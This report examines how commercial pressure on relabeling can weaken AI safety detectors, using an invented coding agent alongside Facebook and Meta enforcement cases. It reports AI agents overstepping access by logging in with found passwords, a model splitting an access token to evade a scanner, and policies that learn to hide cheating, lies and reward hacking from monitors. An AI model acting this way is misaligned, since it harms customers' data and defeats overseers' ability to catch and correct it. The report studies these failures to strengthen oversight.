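# Separation of duties between teams that ship AI policies and teams that own safety detectors

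## The two jobs and the path from a flag to a changed label

Separation of duties is an old bookkeeping rule that the person who holds the money does not also keep the record of it. AI companies face a similar question about dividing duties, because an AI product often contains two models with different jobs. The policy is the trained system that chooses actions or answers. The detector is a separate model that marks the policy's inputs, outputs or actions as harmful or harmless. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes such a pair in *Our Approach to User Safety*. Its detection models flag content, and filters may then block the policy's response. The people who release a policy usually benefit when the detector flags less. The subject of this report is whether they should also have a say in what the detector counts as harmful.

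### The running example

In this example, an invented company sells a coding agent, which is the policy. The agent reads a customer's request and runs commands in the customer's systems until the job is done. The shipping team releases the agent and is responsible for its use, revenue and customers. A second team, the detector owner, has authority over the detector's labels, threshold and retraining. A label is the recorded answer, harmful or harmless, for one case. The threshold is the score above which the detector flags a case. Both teams have agreed on a written definition that counts a run as harmful if the agent reads, copies or changes data that the customer has not authorized it to use for the task.

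An engineer at an insurance firm asks the agent to find out why the nightly billing report fails. The agent gets an access error when it tries the billing database, then searches the project's configuration files and finds a password that someone left there for another job. It logs in with the password and starts to read customer records, and the detector flags the run.

The closest real counterpart is the classifier described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which screens a coding agent's riskier actions before they take effect. Anthropic's log of past incidents includes an agent that hit a login error and searched for other access tokens. Anthropic says the classifier should block that because the tokens could belong to a different task.

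### Four outcomes

A detector can flag a harmless run or miss a harmful one. Suppose the invented company's agent makes 1,000 runs in a day, and 50 of them are harmful.

| | Detector flags the run | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful run | 40 (catches) | 10 (misses, or false negatives) |
| Harmless run | 20 (false positives) | 930 (correct passes) |

The flag rate is the share of runs that the detector flags, here 60 in 1,000, or 6%. Recall is the share of truly harmful runs that it flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are truly harmful, here 40 of 60, or about 67%. The accuracy of recall and precision depends on how well somebody decides which row each run belongs in.

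Misses and false positives affect different people in different ways. In *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents that do offensive security work, a miss is a violation that the agent carries out. A false positive sends a legitimate action to a human for approval, and enough of these requests wear down that person's attention.

A classifier that misses fewer dangerous actions tends to block more harmless ones. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first is quick and is instructed to err toward blocking. It missed 6.6% of dangerous actions in a set of real cases where an agent had overstepped, and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. Adding a slower second stage that reconsiders each flag cut the wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The 17% is a rough figure because the set had only 52 dangerous actions,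 but the increase in misses is clear enough.

Precision depends on how common dangerous actions are, as well as on those two rates. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the full classifier would catch about eight of the ten dangerous actions among 10,000 and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. Five flags in six would be false, so a reviewer doing the job properly would overturn most of them.

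### From the flag to the new boundary

The detector flagged the billing run based on labels and a threshold that the detector owner had chosen. The flag has already hurt the shipping team slightly by raising the flag rate, and it is about to annoy a customer. It also goes on the detector owner's record as either a catch or a false positive, but the owner does not yet know which.

The response to a flagged run is a product decision. In the example, both teams decided together that the company would block it. Other designs are gentler. Anthropic's coding agent receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer route, and a human takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a fallback, which sends flagged biology questions to a less capable model. OpenAI holds some cybersecurity and biology requests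 for an extra check and may offer a retry with a weaker model in the meantime. Gentler responses make each false positive less of a problem for the shipping team. Anthropic says a wrong block in its coding agent leads to a single retry.

The insurance engineer has lost an afternoon and complains that the database belongs to the firm and the agent was doing what the engineer asked. The shipping team runs customer support, so it hears the complaint first. For such complaints, OpenAI has a thumbs-down button and a support channel for people whose harmless requests it keeps blocking. It tells users that feedback from the button helps improve its systems.

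Complaints are lopsided evidence because the engineer writes in, while the policyholders whose records the agent was reading don't know that anything happened. Customers also cannot complain about a flag they cannot see. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, followed one such case in June 2026, when Anthropic had set its Claude Fable model to give weaker help on some AI-development requests without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the flags visible.

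Next, a human reviewer opens the billing run. Suppose the review queue was long and the shipping team lent some of its engineers to clear it. The reviewer's manager then gains if the reviewer calls the run harmless. A reviewer from the team that owns the detector would lean the other way, because that team is blamed for misses and may be reluctant to admit a false alarm. Reviewers can also overturn flags in good faith. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, blind human review rejected all 31 of an automatic checker's raw findings as false alarms.

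The reviewer relabels the case from harmful to harmless, which changes the recorded answer that the company uses to train or test the detector. This closes a complaint for the shipping team. For the detector owner, it either corrects a wrong label or replaces a correct one, and the owner can't tell which from the new label alone.

The detector owner then retrains the detector on the billing run and several hundred other relabeled runs. The detector no longer flags an agent for logging in with a password it found, provided the database belongs to the customer. The engineer had complained about one run, but the change moves the boundary between what the detector flags and what it lets pass for every customer. Any change to labels, written definitions, threshold, training data or exemptions that moves this boundary is a boundary change. The example company requires a sign-off, a recorded approval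 without which the change cannot take effect. The detector owner gives it after the new labels have already largely determined where the boundary falls.

A company can use two sets of cases to see what changed between detector versions. The reference set is a fixed collection of cases with settled labels, kept out of training and used to test every version. The disagreement set contains the cases on which the old and new detectors give different answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a retest that shows why the disagreement set is worth reading. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the strengthened classifier on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, a loss that an improved overall score would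 have hidden.

### The shipping team's case

The shipping team has good reasons to want fewer false positives. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Students and people who wanted a lab result explained got a weaker model. OpenAI concedes that its cybersecurity safeguards, which it is still calibrating, may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work.

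Too many interruptions can also make a product less safe, because users stop paying attention or switch the checks off. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts. It then hired 1,053 testers and slipped one plainly dangerous command into each tester's session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, but the gap is large enough to support the shipping team's claim that a check people tolerate may protect them better than a stricter one they ignore. Reducing interruptions also has commercial value. Business customers who used the classifier in place of prompts shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though more enthusiastic teams may have adopted it sooner.

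The shipping team also knows things that the detector owner does not, because it reads the complaints and learns how insurers set up their databases. Without this information, a detector owner would leave real mistakes in place for months. So the shipping team needs a way to report suspected false positives and have someone act on them. Letting the same team write the new label goes further, and accountants have long been wary of the equivalent in their own field.

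### Who holds, who records, who authorizes

The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2019) gives the example of a supply room where one person controls access and another keeps the inventory records. Someone who did both could steal a box and write it off. The Center, a US body affiliated with the accountants' institute, gives two reasons for separating the jobs. Two people are less likely to collude than one person is to cheat, and they are less likely to make the same mistake. The second reason applies to AI labels even when everyone is honest.

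US federal agencies work under the same principle. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), tells managers to divide four responsibilities so that no one person controls a whole transaction. The *Segregation of Duties Handbook* gives an example from a local government office, where one employee handles cash but cannot alter the ledger, and the colleagues who keep the accounts, check the deposits and transfer funds have no access to customers' payments.

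The detector's decisions match these duties fairly well:

- Holding the asset corresponds to running the policy and earning the revenue from it, which is the shipping team's job.
- Recording corresponds to writing the label on each case.
- Authorizing corresponds to the sign-off on a boundary change.
- Reviewing corresponds to testing the new detector on the reference set and reading the disagreement set.

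In the billing run, the shipping team held the asset and also wrote the record through the engineer it had lent, like a storekeeper who keeps the inventory book.

The comparison is imperfect because an auditor can simply count the boxes in a supply room, but counting harmful runs requires first judging which ones are harmful. Accounting also involves estimates, such as how many loans will go unpaid. The Center for Audit Quality accepts that these estimates have a range of reasonable answers, and that controls can govern how people make judgments but can't remove the need for them. Deciding whether the insurance engineer authorized that login is much more like estimating loan losses than counting boxes. GAO also warns that colluding employees can defeat the separation, and that an organization with too few people to divide the work needs other controls instead. A small AI company may well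 be in that position.

### Correction and drift

Suppose the reviewer finds that the insurer's settings, saved a month before the run, allowed the agent to use that password on the billing database. The detector had no access to those settings. Under the agreed definition, the customer had authorized the login, so the new label corrects an error.

Now suppose that no such setting exists. The reviewer reasons that the engineer wanted the report fixed, that the agent logs in this way every day, and that no customer has objected before. The label still changes to harmless. "Authorized" now means something like "useful for the task", although nobody decided that it should. This is drift, in which the definition moves to fit what the policy does.

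Both stories can leave the same entry in the company's files, perhaps with the same note, "user authorized". They are hard to tell apart because customers seldom say exactly what they permit. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), which does not mention overwriting the code's history. A human reviewer has the same limited evidence. Anthropic's strict rule treats whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Under that rule, the billing run stays labeled harmful unless the settings turn up. A company that prefers a looser rule should change the written definition openly, with a date and a sign-off, before anyone relabels a run under it.

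Better records help. When Anthropic re-graded flagged coding sessions in 2026, it gave each one separate scores for the severity of the harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A reviewer who had to score the billing run this way could not quietly record "the customer probably wouldn't mind" as "the customer agreed".

Anthropic's biology update is harder to classify. At launch, the company deliberately set the classifier's boundary wide, including a margin of requests that were almost certainly harmless. It later rewrote the classifier's rules, took comments from internal and external experts, built new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the company's idea of harm stayed the same and only the margin shrank, this was an open and justified boundary change. Recall on harmful requests before and after the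 update would be the evidence for that, but in the announcement Anthropic says only that the new classifier still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use material, meaning work that could serve good or bad ends.

One relabeled run will rarely show whether a company is correcting its labels or letting them drift, but a few hundred might if reviewers write down their reasons. Reasons based on permissions the customer gave before the run suggest correction, while those based on what the agent usually does suggest drift.

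## How relabeling can cut the flag rate while more harm gets through

Most managers will look at the flag rate, while few will read several hundred reviewers' notes. The flag rate is very easy to calculate because nobody has to decide which runs were harmful, but this also means that two detectors with the same flag rate can let through very different amounts of harm.

### What makes up the flag rate

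Flags come from harmful runs that the detector catches and from harmless runs that it flags by mistake. Prevalence is the share of all runs that are truly harmful, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that the detector flags. Together with recall, they give the flag rate:

*flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate*

Suppose the invented company's coding agent now makes 1,000,000 runs a month, 2,000 of them harmful. The detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, so it catches 1,800 harmful runs and wrongly flags 9,980 harmless ones. That makes 11,780 flags, for a flag rate of about 1.2% and a precision of 15.3%.

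A drop in the flag rate doesn't show whether the agent is doing less harm, the detector is raising fewer false alarms, or the detector is missing more harmful runs. The rate also barely changes with the amount of harm, because harmful runs are so rare. Flags would fall by less than 8% if the agent did half as much harm, and by about 15% if the detector stopped catching harmful runs.

A steady flag rate can mislead too. *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of detectors for toxic online comments, followed one detector as the comments changed over time. The share of comments it predicted to be toxic hardly changed, while the rate of attacks on people's identity rose by about three percentage points. The risk that the detector would miss toxic comments also rose, by a smaller amount.

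### Two changes that halve the flags

In change A, the detector owner gives the detector access to customers' permission settings. The detector stops flagging 5,890 harmless runs, which halves total flags to 5,890 and doubles precision to 30.6%. It still catches the same number of harmful runs, so recall stays at 90%.

In change B, reviewers relabel as harmless every run in which the agent logs in to a customer's database with a password it found. These include 5,890 flagged runs, 400 of them actually harmful. After retraining, the detector no longer flags them. Flags again fall to 5,890 and precision rises to 23.8%, but recall drops to 70%.

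Someone who saw only flags and precision would call both changes improvements. Change B would also pass a casual inspection, because the reviewers were right about 93% of the runs they relabeled. A manager who checked 20 of those runs would expect to find one or two mistakes. But the 400 mistakes are more than a fifth of everything the detector used to catch.

Even a recall figure can understate the drop in recall if the company calculates it from the new labels. The 400 runs no longer count as harmful, so the detector appears to catch 1,400 of 1,600, or 87.5%. Recall would appear to fall by 2.5 points when it had actually fallen by 20. To see the full drop, the company has to use labels it settled before the change.

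### How the policy adapts

So far the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Now suppose that it used to get past some login errors by widening its own access rights, which the detector flags, but starts using passwords it finds instead. It still reads the same records without permission, but the detector no longer flags these runs. If 700 of the 1,400 harmful runs that the detector was still catching shift in this way, flags fall to 5,190 and recall to 35%.

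| | Start | Change A | Change B | Change B, after the agent adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 11,780 | 5,890 | 5,890 | 5,190 |
| Harmful runs caught | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,400 | 700 |
| Harmful runs that pass | 200 | 200 | 600 | 1,300 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 70% | 35% |
| Precision | 15.3% | 30.6% | 23.8% | 13.5% |

Precision ends up lower than at the start. The shipping team can now correctly point out that almost seven flags in eight are false, and ask for another round of relabeling.

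This shift can happen without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a policy tries many ways of doing a task, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If flags reduce reward, and the detector flags widening access rights but not using a found password, training favors using the password. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, the evolutionary biologist Hochberg (2026) treats such training as a form of natural selection and works out when it favors misbehavior that a detector misses.

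In Hochberg's model, a completed task earns a reward of 1, and any attempt to cheat subtracts *k*. The detector catches open cheating with probability *d*, and a catch forfeits the reward, so open cheating returns 1 − *d* − *k* on average. Concealing the cheating subtracts a further *c* but lowers the probability of being caught to *h*, so it returns 1 − *h* − *c* − *k* on average. Concealment therefore returns more than open cheating whenever *d* − *h* is greater than *c*.

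Hochberg counts cheating as concealed whenever the detector catches it less often, whatever the reason, so the relabeled logins count as concealed. After change B, *h* is close to zero for them. If *d* is 0.9, the agent gains by switching to a found password unless the switch uses up more than 90% of the reward, and it probably uses up almost none.

The model also predicts where and when the shift will happen. On tasks that the policy is confident it can do honestly, honest work earns more reward than concealed cheating, and the penalty restores honest work. The shift should happen on other tasks, such as those where the agent has just hit an access error. Concealed cheating also takes longer to spread if it is rare at first, so a test soon after a boundary change may find nothing wrong. Relabeled behavior may spread faster than most, because reviewers tend to relabel behavior they see often.

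A company can get the same result without penalizing flags in training. Suppose it has two candidate versions of the agent, each with 2,000 harmful runs a month, and one does more of its harm through found passwords. That version gets fewer flags because the detector misses more of its harm. If the company chooses the version with fewer flags, it releases that one. Training a policy only on runs that the detector passed has a similar effect.

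According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves the training rewards of flagged samples unchanged because penalizing them might select for concealment. Even without that penalty, a company can still favor concealment when it chooses between versions.

Some policies adapt within a single task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a scanner blocked an internal model because it detected an access token. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them at runtime, so the token did not appear whole until the program ran.

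### Experiments on training against a detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested how much a detector's recall matters. They trained language models on questions that each had a truthful and a deceptive answer. A lie detector influenced the labels, so that an undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. Lying was therefore the best strategy for a policy that could evade the detector.

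The trained policy lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. The lying rate jumped suddenly as recall fell, and below a recall of about 70% nearly all answers were deceptive. Change B lowers the recall of the company's detector from 90% to 70%, which would be dangerous in this experiment. Cundy and Gleave expect the tipping point to vary with the data, so their 70% figure can't be used as a safety standard for a coding agent.

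The high rates of lying came from a training method in which the policy generates several answers and learns which score best. When the policy learned only from fixed pairs of answers, it lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of recall. A strong penalty for straying from the original, honest model also kept the rate low. But a company that wants more capable agents has reasons to train the policy on its own answers and to weaken the penalty.

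Some detectors start with much lower recall than these. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a monitor flagged an average of only 18% of the runs in which models exploited a faulty reward.

Training a policy against a detector can also make the detector rate cheating solutions as less suspicious than honest ones. In *hacktrace* (2026), researchers penalized a coding policy using a simple detector that looked at the words in its files. During one stretch of training, 46% of the solutions that passed the tests were cheats, compared with 1.5% when the study's own detector set the penalty. Given one cheating and one honest solution, the word-based detector scored the cheat as more suspicious only 13% to 18% of the time, worse than the 50% expected by chance.

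### Why review moves labels one way

Reviewers make mistakes in both directions, but only some of those mistakes get reviewed again. If a reviewer wrongly confirms that a harmless run was harmful, the detector keeps flagging similar runs and customers keep complaining, so another reviewer will probably get a chance to fix the error. If a reviewer wrongly relabels a harmful run as harmless, the retrained detector stops flagging similar runs, and they drop out of the queue. Harmful runs that the detector originally missed were never in the queue. So even unbiased reviewers can shift the detector toward letting more runs through.

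Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that doctors are more likely to order the definitive test for people who screen positive, because that test may be invasive or expensive. Sick people who screen negative then go uncounted, and the screening test's recall looks too high. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test.

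If the invented company reviews every flagged run and none of the runs that pass, it has an extreme case of this bias. At the start, it finds 1,800 harmful runs, all of which the detector flagged, and calculates a recall of 100%. After change B and the agent's adaptation, it would find 700 harmful runs, even using the old definition, and again calculate 100%, although true recall has fallen from 90% to 35%.

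Precision is easier to measure. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that it stays unbiased if the decision to check a case depends only on the test result, but not if that decision also depends on other information about the case. A company that mainly reviews flags that customers have complained about will therefore get a biased estimate of precision as well, probably one that is too low.

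The statisticians Begg and Greenes published an early correction for verification bias in 1983. For each screening result, positive or negative, it takes the rate of disease among the people doctors checked and applies that rate to everyone with the same result. The company could do the same by reviewing all 11,780 flags and a random 10,000 of the 988,220 runs that passed. The sample should contain about two harmful runs. Scaling that count to all the runs that passed gives 198 misses and a recall of 90%.

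But a few harmful runs in the sample can change the estimate substantially. Estimated recall is 100% if the sample contains none, which would happen about 13% of the time, and 78% if it contains five. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* reports this weakness in the standard corrections.

The sample is better at detecting a large loss. After change B and the agent's adaptation, 10,000 passed runs would contain about 13 harmful ones instead of two, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the reviewers would see this difference only if they applied the old definition. Under the new labels, they would count the found-password logins as harmless and find about two again.

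Computer scientists call the same gap the selective labels problem. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that person, so the known outcomes don't come from a random sample of defendants. Researchers often correct for unrepresentative samples by giving more weight to underrepresented cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that this fails for cases that had no chance of getting a label. A harmful run that scores far below the threshold is such a case, so the company can't account for it by reweighting the runs it flagged.

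Unrecorded reasons make a detector even harder to test. When decision makers relied on information missing from the data, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only partial answers about how an algorithm would perform. A reviewer who clears a run after a phone call with the customer and writes nothing down creates the same problem for anyone who later tests the detector.

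Like the invented company, real companies can have better evidence about the harm they caught than about the harm they missed. Anthropic took the 52 dangerous actions in its test of real cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterward, so the 17% miss rate covers only harm that someone noticed. Anthropic's later comparison of its classifier with manual approval had a similar limit, because all of the sessions came from a pool that the company's safety pipeline had already flagged. Within that pool, serious unintended harm appeared in 2.4% of the sessions that used the classifier and 6.3% of those that relied on manual approval.

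### Retraining on the results

One-sided labels do more damage when the company trains the next detector on them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such feedback loops, warns that their effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. It covers loops that affect test data as well as training data.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on cases with known outcomes can produce a model as far from the right one as the permitted settings allow. In lending terms, their example is a population in which everyone would repay, but the lender's model rejects nine in ten applicants. The lender sees repayments only from the people it accepted, so it concludes that the feature distinguishing them predicts repayment and gives that feature as much weight as it can. With complete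 data, it would give the feature no weight. The applicants' behavior never changes in this example, so the error comes entirely from the missing labels.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming the worst, within known limits, about unlabeled cases. In their lending simulations, this performed nearly as well as training with complete information. For a safety detector, it would mean treating an unreviewed run as possibly harmful. The shipping team would reasonably expect this to produce more false positives.

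Even correct relabels can make a detector worse. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) studied detectors that find defects in images by comparing them with stored normal examples. When a person identified a false alarm, the system added that image to the store. Without a filter, these additions made the detector worse on categories it already covered well. Adding only the parts of an image that differed enough from the stored examples made the process safe to leave running. The coding agent's detector could fail similarly if hundreds of properly authorized logins taught it that logging in is generally harmless.

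Small review errors also add up. Suppose that before each retraining, reviewers check every run that still has a correct harmful label and wrongly change 5% of those labels. After ten rounds, about 60% of the labels (0.95^10) would remain. Of the original 1,800 harmful runs the detector caught, about 1,080 would still be labeled harmful.

This calculation assumes that the error rate stays at 5%, that every remaining label comes up in every round and that nobody restores a label. Real errors would probably cluster in the disputed cases, so fewer labels might be lost per round once those had been changed. Losses might also speed up if each retrained detector made neighboring cases look more harmless to reviewers. The assumption about restoring labels matters most. If a second group of reviewers restored 20% of the wrongly changed labels in each round, about 81% of labels would be correct after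 ten rounds, and that share would level off at 80% instead of falling toward zero.

### Whether falling flags usually mean improvement

The shipping team could answer that most real reductions in flags are improvements. When 85% of flags are false, almost any sensible change will remove mainly false ones. Training against a detector can also work, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, where the policies trained with high-recall detectors became mostly honest.

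Hochberg found further support for this view in published training runs of coding models, 266 with penalties from a deception detector and 29 without. The models could see one test of their code, while the researchers kept others hidden. Without a penalty, 21 of 29 runs produced models that scored more than 30 percentage points higher on the visible test than on the full set. At the strongest penalty, 13 of 90 did. Stronger penalties went with fewer hidden failures, the opposite of what we would expect if the models had simply learned concealment.

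A low detector score is still poor evidence about any one model. In the same data, 75 of the 119 penalized runs with low scores had a gap of more than ten points between the visible test and the full set. Hochberg then had the detector score each model's output again, as read by a frozen copy of the original model. Of the 119 runs, 67 scored low on both checks, and 33 of those still had the gap. So even if the shipping team is right about the average case, it may be wrong about the version it wants to release.

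At a false positive rate of 1%, a harmless agent would still draw 10,000 flags a month. A drop in harmful runs alone therefore can't account for a fall from 11,780 flags to 5,890, unless the harmless runs have also become less suspicious. Most of the fall must come from fewer false positives, and the team that made the change should be able to show which ones disappeared and why.

The company could also keep the old detector running silently beside the new one. If the old detector's flags fall as well, the agent's behavior has changed. If they stay at 11,780, only the detector has changed, and reviewing a sample of the cases where the two detectors disagree would show whether the change was an improvement.

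Hochberg suggests comparing the detector used in training with an independent one that isn't used in training or to choose between versions. In an illustrative simulation, flags from the training detector fell about tenfold after a penalty, while those from the independent detector settled at six times that level. The comparison works only if the independent detector is better at catching the concealed behavior and someone has measured both detectors' error rates. Two detectors trained on the same relabeled runs would miss the same harm, so comparing them would not reveal it.

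Some companies already review outputs that passed. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes human raters who review about 300 explanations a week, including those that an automatic judge approved, sent for revision or dropped. A sample that small can be enough to find common mistakes, but 300 random passed runs of the coding agent would usually contain no harmful ones, even after recall had fallen to 35%. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic as well as tests on recorded incidents. The tests alone could cover only failures that someone had already found.

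The outside test of Anthropic's classifier is better evidence of a real improvement. Across the attacks Apollo Research shared with the company and those it held back, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The correct label for each attack was known, so the classifier could not score well just by flagging less.

OpenAI did something similar when it replayed a small set of past incidents with its new monitor for long-running agents. The monitor caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low severity. The company has since kept tuning the monitor to reduce interruptions "without weakening the safeguards", but it gives no replay results for the tuned version. Those results would show any loss of recall.

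## How commercial pressure reaches labeling decisions

In the running example, pressure reached the label through an engineer whom the shipping team had lent to the review queue. A company can also weaken a detector without going near its reviewers. The best-documented cases come from social media, banking and self-driving cars, and the pressure in them took four routes:

- A team with other interests had a right to be consulted on decisions, or to veto them.
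- Managers capped the revenue that enforcement could cost.
- Managers capped the number of investigators, or the number of alerts they would look at.
- Engineers suppressed false alarms so that the product ran more smoothly.

### A right to be consulted or to veto

The fullest inside account of a veto is *Political Influences on Content Policy*, an internal Facebook memo that a departing employee posted in December 2020. Facebook's content policy staff wrote and applied the rules on what people could post, while its Public Policy team managed government relations. The employee wrote that the company routinely asked Public Policy for input on enforcing rules, drafting new ones and designing algorithms, and that the team often blocked changes that could hurt powerful politicians.

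The author gave examples from 2020. In July, a veto stopped a set of changes to group recommendations, explicitly because they might upset political actors. Earlier that year, Public Policy had filed several requests to reconsider "repeat offender" marks, which Facebook gave to publishers that kept posting misinformation. Most of the requests concerned large conservative publishers, including Breitbart and PragerU, and Facebook overturned many of the marks. In one request, Public Policy warned that the publisher was "extremely sensitive" and had complained publicly before.

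In another example, Facebook changed a label that had already been recorded. In 2019 Live Action, an anti-abortion group, posted a video claiming that abortion is never medically necessary. An outside fact-checker, Health Feedback, rated it "False", and Facebook labeled it as such. The group lobbied against the rating, Republican senators complained, and Facebook complained to the fact-checkers' network that the checkers had ties to advocacy groups. Facebook then changed the video's status to "Not Eligible" for fact-checking, relying on a policy that it was still drafting and, as far as the author knew, never released. The network later upheld the original rating, though it agreed that the checkers should have disclosed their ties. The complaint therefore had some merit, but Facebook removed the video from fact-checking even though a process for hearing the complaint existed.

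This is one employee's account, and much of the support for it is in links that only Facebook staff could open. The company did confirm part of one example, in which its head of public policy in India opposed penalizing a politician accused of hate speech. A spokesman acknowledged that she had raised the political fallout but said it was not the only factor.

The author wanted a firewall like the one between a newspaper's newsroom and its business side. Content policy staff would apply existing rules without input from Public Policy, communications or other outward-facing teams. Public Policy would still manage relationships and explain decisions to politicians, but would not help make those decisions. Defenders of the existing arrangement said Public Policy supplied translation, local context and knowledge of regulatory risks. The author thought an independent team could supply these too.

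A colleague commented that Twitter already kept the two functions in separate reporting lines, so Facebook had chosen not to. Twitter's example is good evidence that a large platform can separate them, but the colleague gave no evidence that Twitter's decisions were fairer.

Another colleague disagreed with the whole approach. They thought Facebook was already suppressing too much speech, doubted that fact-checkers were politically neutral, and saw a contradiction in objecting to executives' interventions while asking the company to be more opinionated. The author conceded that the argument wasn't fully coherent, but replied that an organization can hold strong views without being partisan, citing the *Financial Times* and the *Economist* as examples. The colleague's worry also applies to safety detectors, because a firewall would protect a detector owner with bad judgment as well as one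 with good judgment.

The pressure at Facebook was political, so the memo can't show that sales staff influence labels, but the timing and the incentive also apply to commercial pressure. Public Policy could step in after Facebook had flagged a particular publisher, and its job was to keep that publisher's allies content. In May 2020 Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, complained that one organization was "responsible for both the rules of the platform and keeping governments happy". A shipping team that could step in at the same point would probably do so for its largest customers.

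Safety staff may also respond to a veto by disguising what they are doing. In another post that month, the Facebook memo's author guessed that teams struggled to get sign-off for showing harmful posts to fewer people, so they started projects that were nominally about what users valued and chose which ones to launch mainly by how much harmful content they reduced. A colleague who had worked on such projects largely agreed, calling them something of a compromise between the possible and the ideal. If that is right, the stated reason for a boundary change can be unreliable even when the change makes the product safer.

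### A cap on lost revenue

In late 2025 Reuters published a series on fraudulent advertising based on internal documents from Meta, Facebook's parent company, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's systems estimate how likely it is that an advertiser is committing fraud, and the company bans advertisers only when that estimate reaches 95%. It charges likely scammers below the cutoff more to win ad auctions, to deter them.

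Suppose that banning an honest advertiser does harm *W*, leaving a scammer in place does harm *M*, and the probability of fraud is *p*. Banning is worthwhile if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*. A 95% cutoff therefore makes sense only if *W* is 19 times *M*, which means one wrongful ban is as bad as 19 scammers who keep advertising. The higher auction prices soften this somewhat, because Meta still takes some action against scammers it doesn't ban. But Meta bans none of the advertisers who score 90%, even though nine in ten of them are scammers if the estimates are accurate.

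In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. This limit covered legitimate ads blocked by mistake as well as scams. Meta had estimated that its riskiest scam ads brought in $3.5 billion every six months. Even if the team had blocked only those ads, it could have removed less than 4% of them by value.

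A cap on lost revenue also restricts enforcement most when fraud is most common. If scam advertising doubles, blocking the same share of it loses twice as much revenue, so the team reaches its limit with more fraud still running. The invented company would have the same problem if it set its detector owner a monthly limit on lost revenue. During a bad month, the owner would have to raise the threshold.

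Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager overseeing the work had told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails," which suggests the team treated it as one. Stone also said that the documents gave a selective view, that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months, and that charging suspected scammers more had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced revenue. The fall in reports is encouraging but hard to interpret, because people may stop reporting if nothing happens. In 2023 Meta's own safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports of scam messages.

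Meta gave more chances to advertisers who spent more. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open. Flagged ads from Meta's top Chinese agencies stayed up until a human reviewed them, which could take days or never happen.

In May 2025 Meta staff reviewed 800 advertising accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in the previous month. More than three quarters of the spending came from accounts with this protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind them, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, but first wanted to check that the ad growth staff wouldn't object. A revenue limit had thus led to a process very similar to Facebook's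 consultations with Public Policy. Stone said that the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

Enforcement worked when Meta allowed it to. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads' share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said Meta had always intended the team to be temporary.

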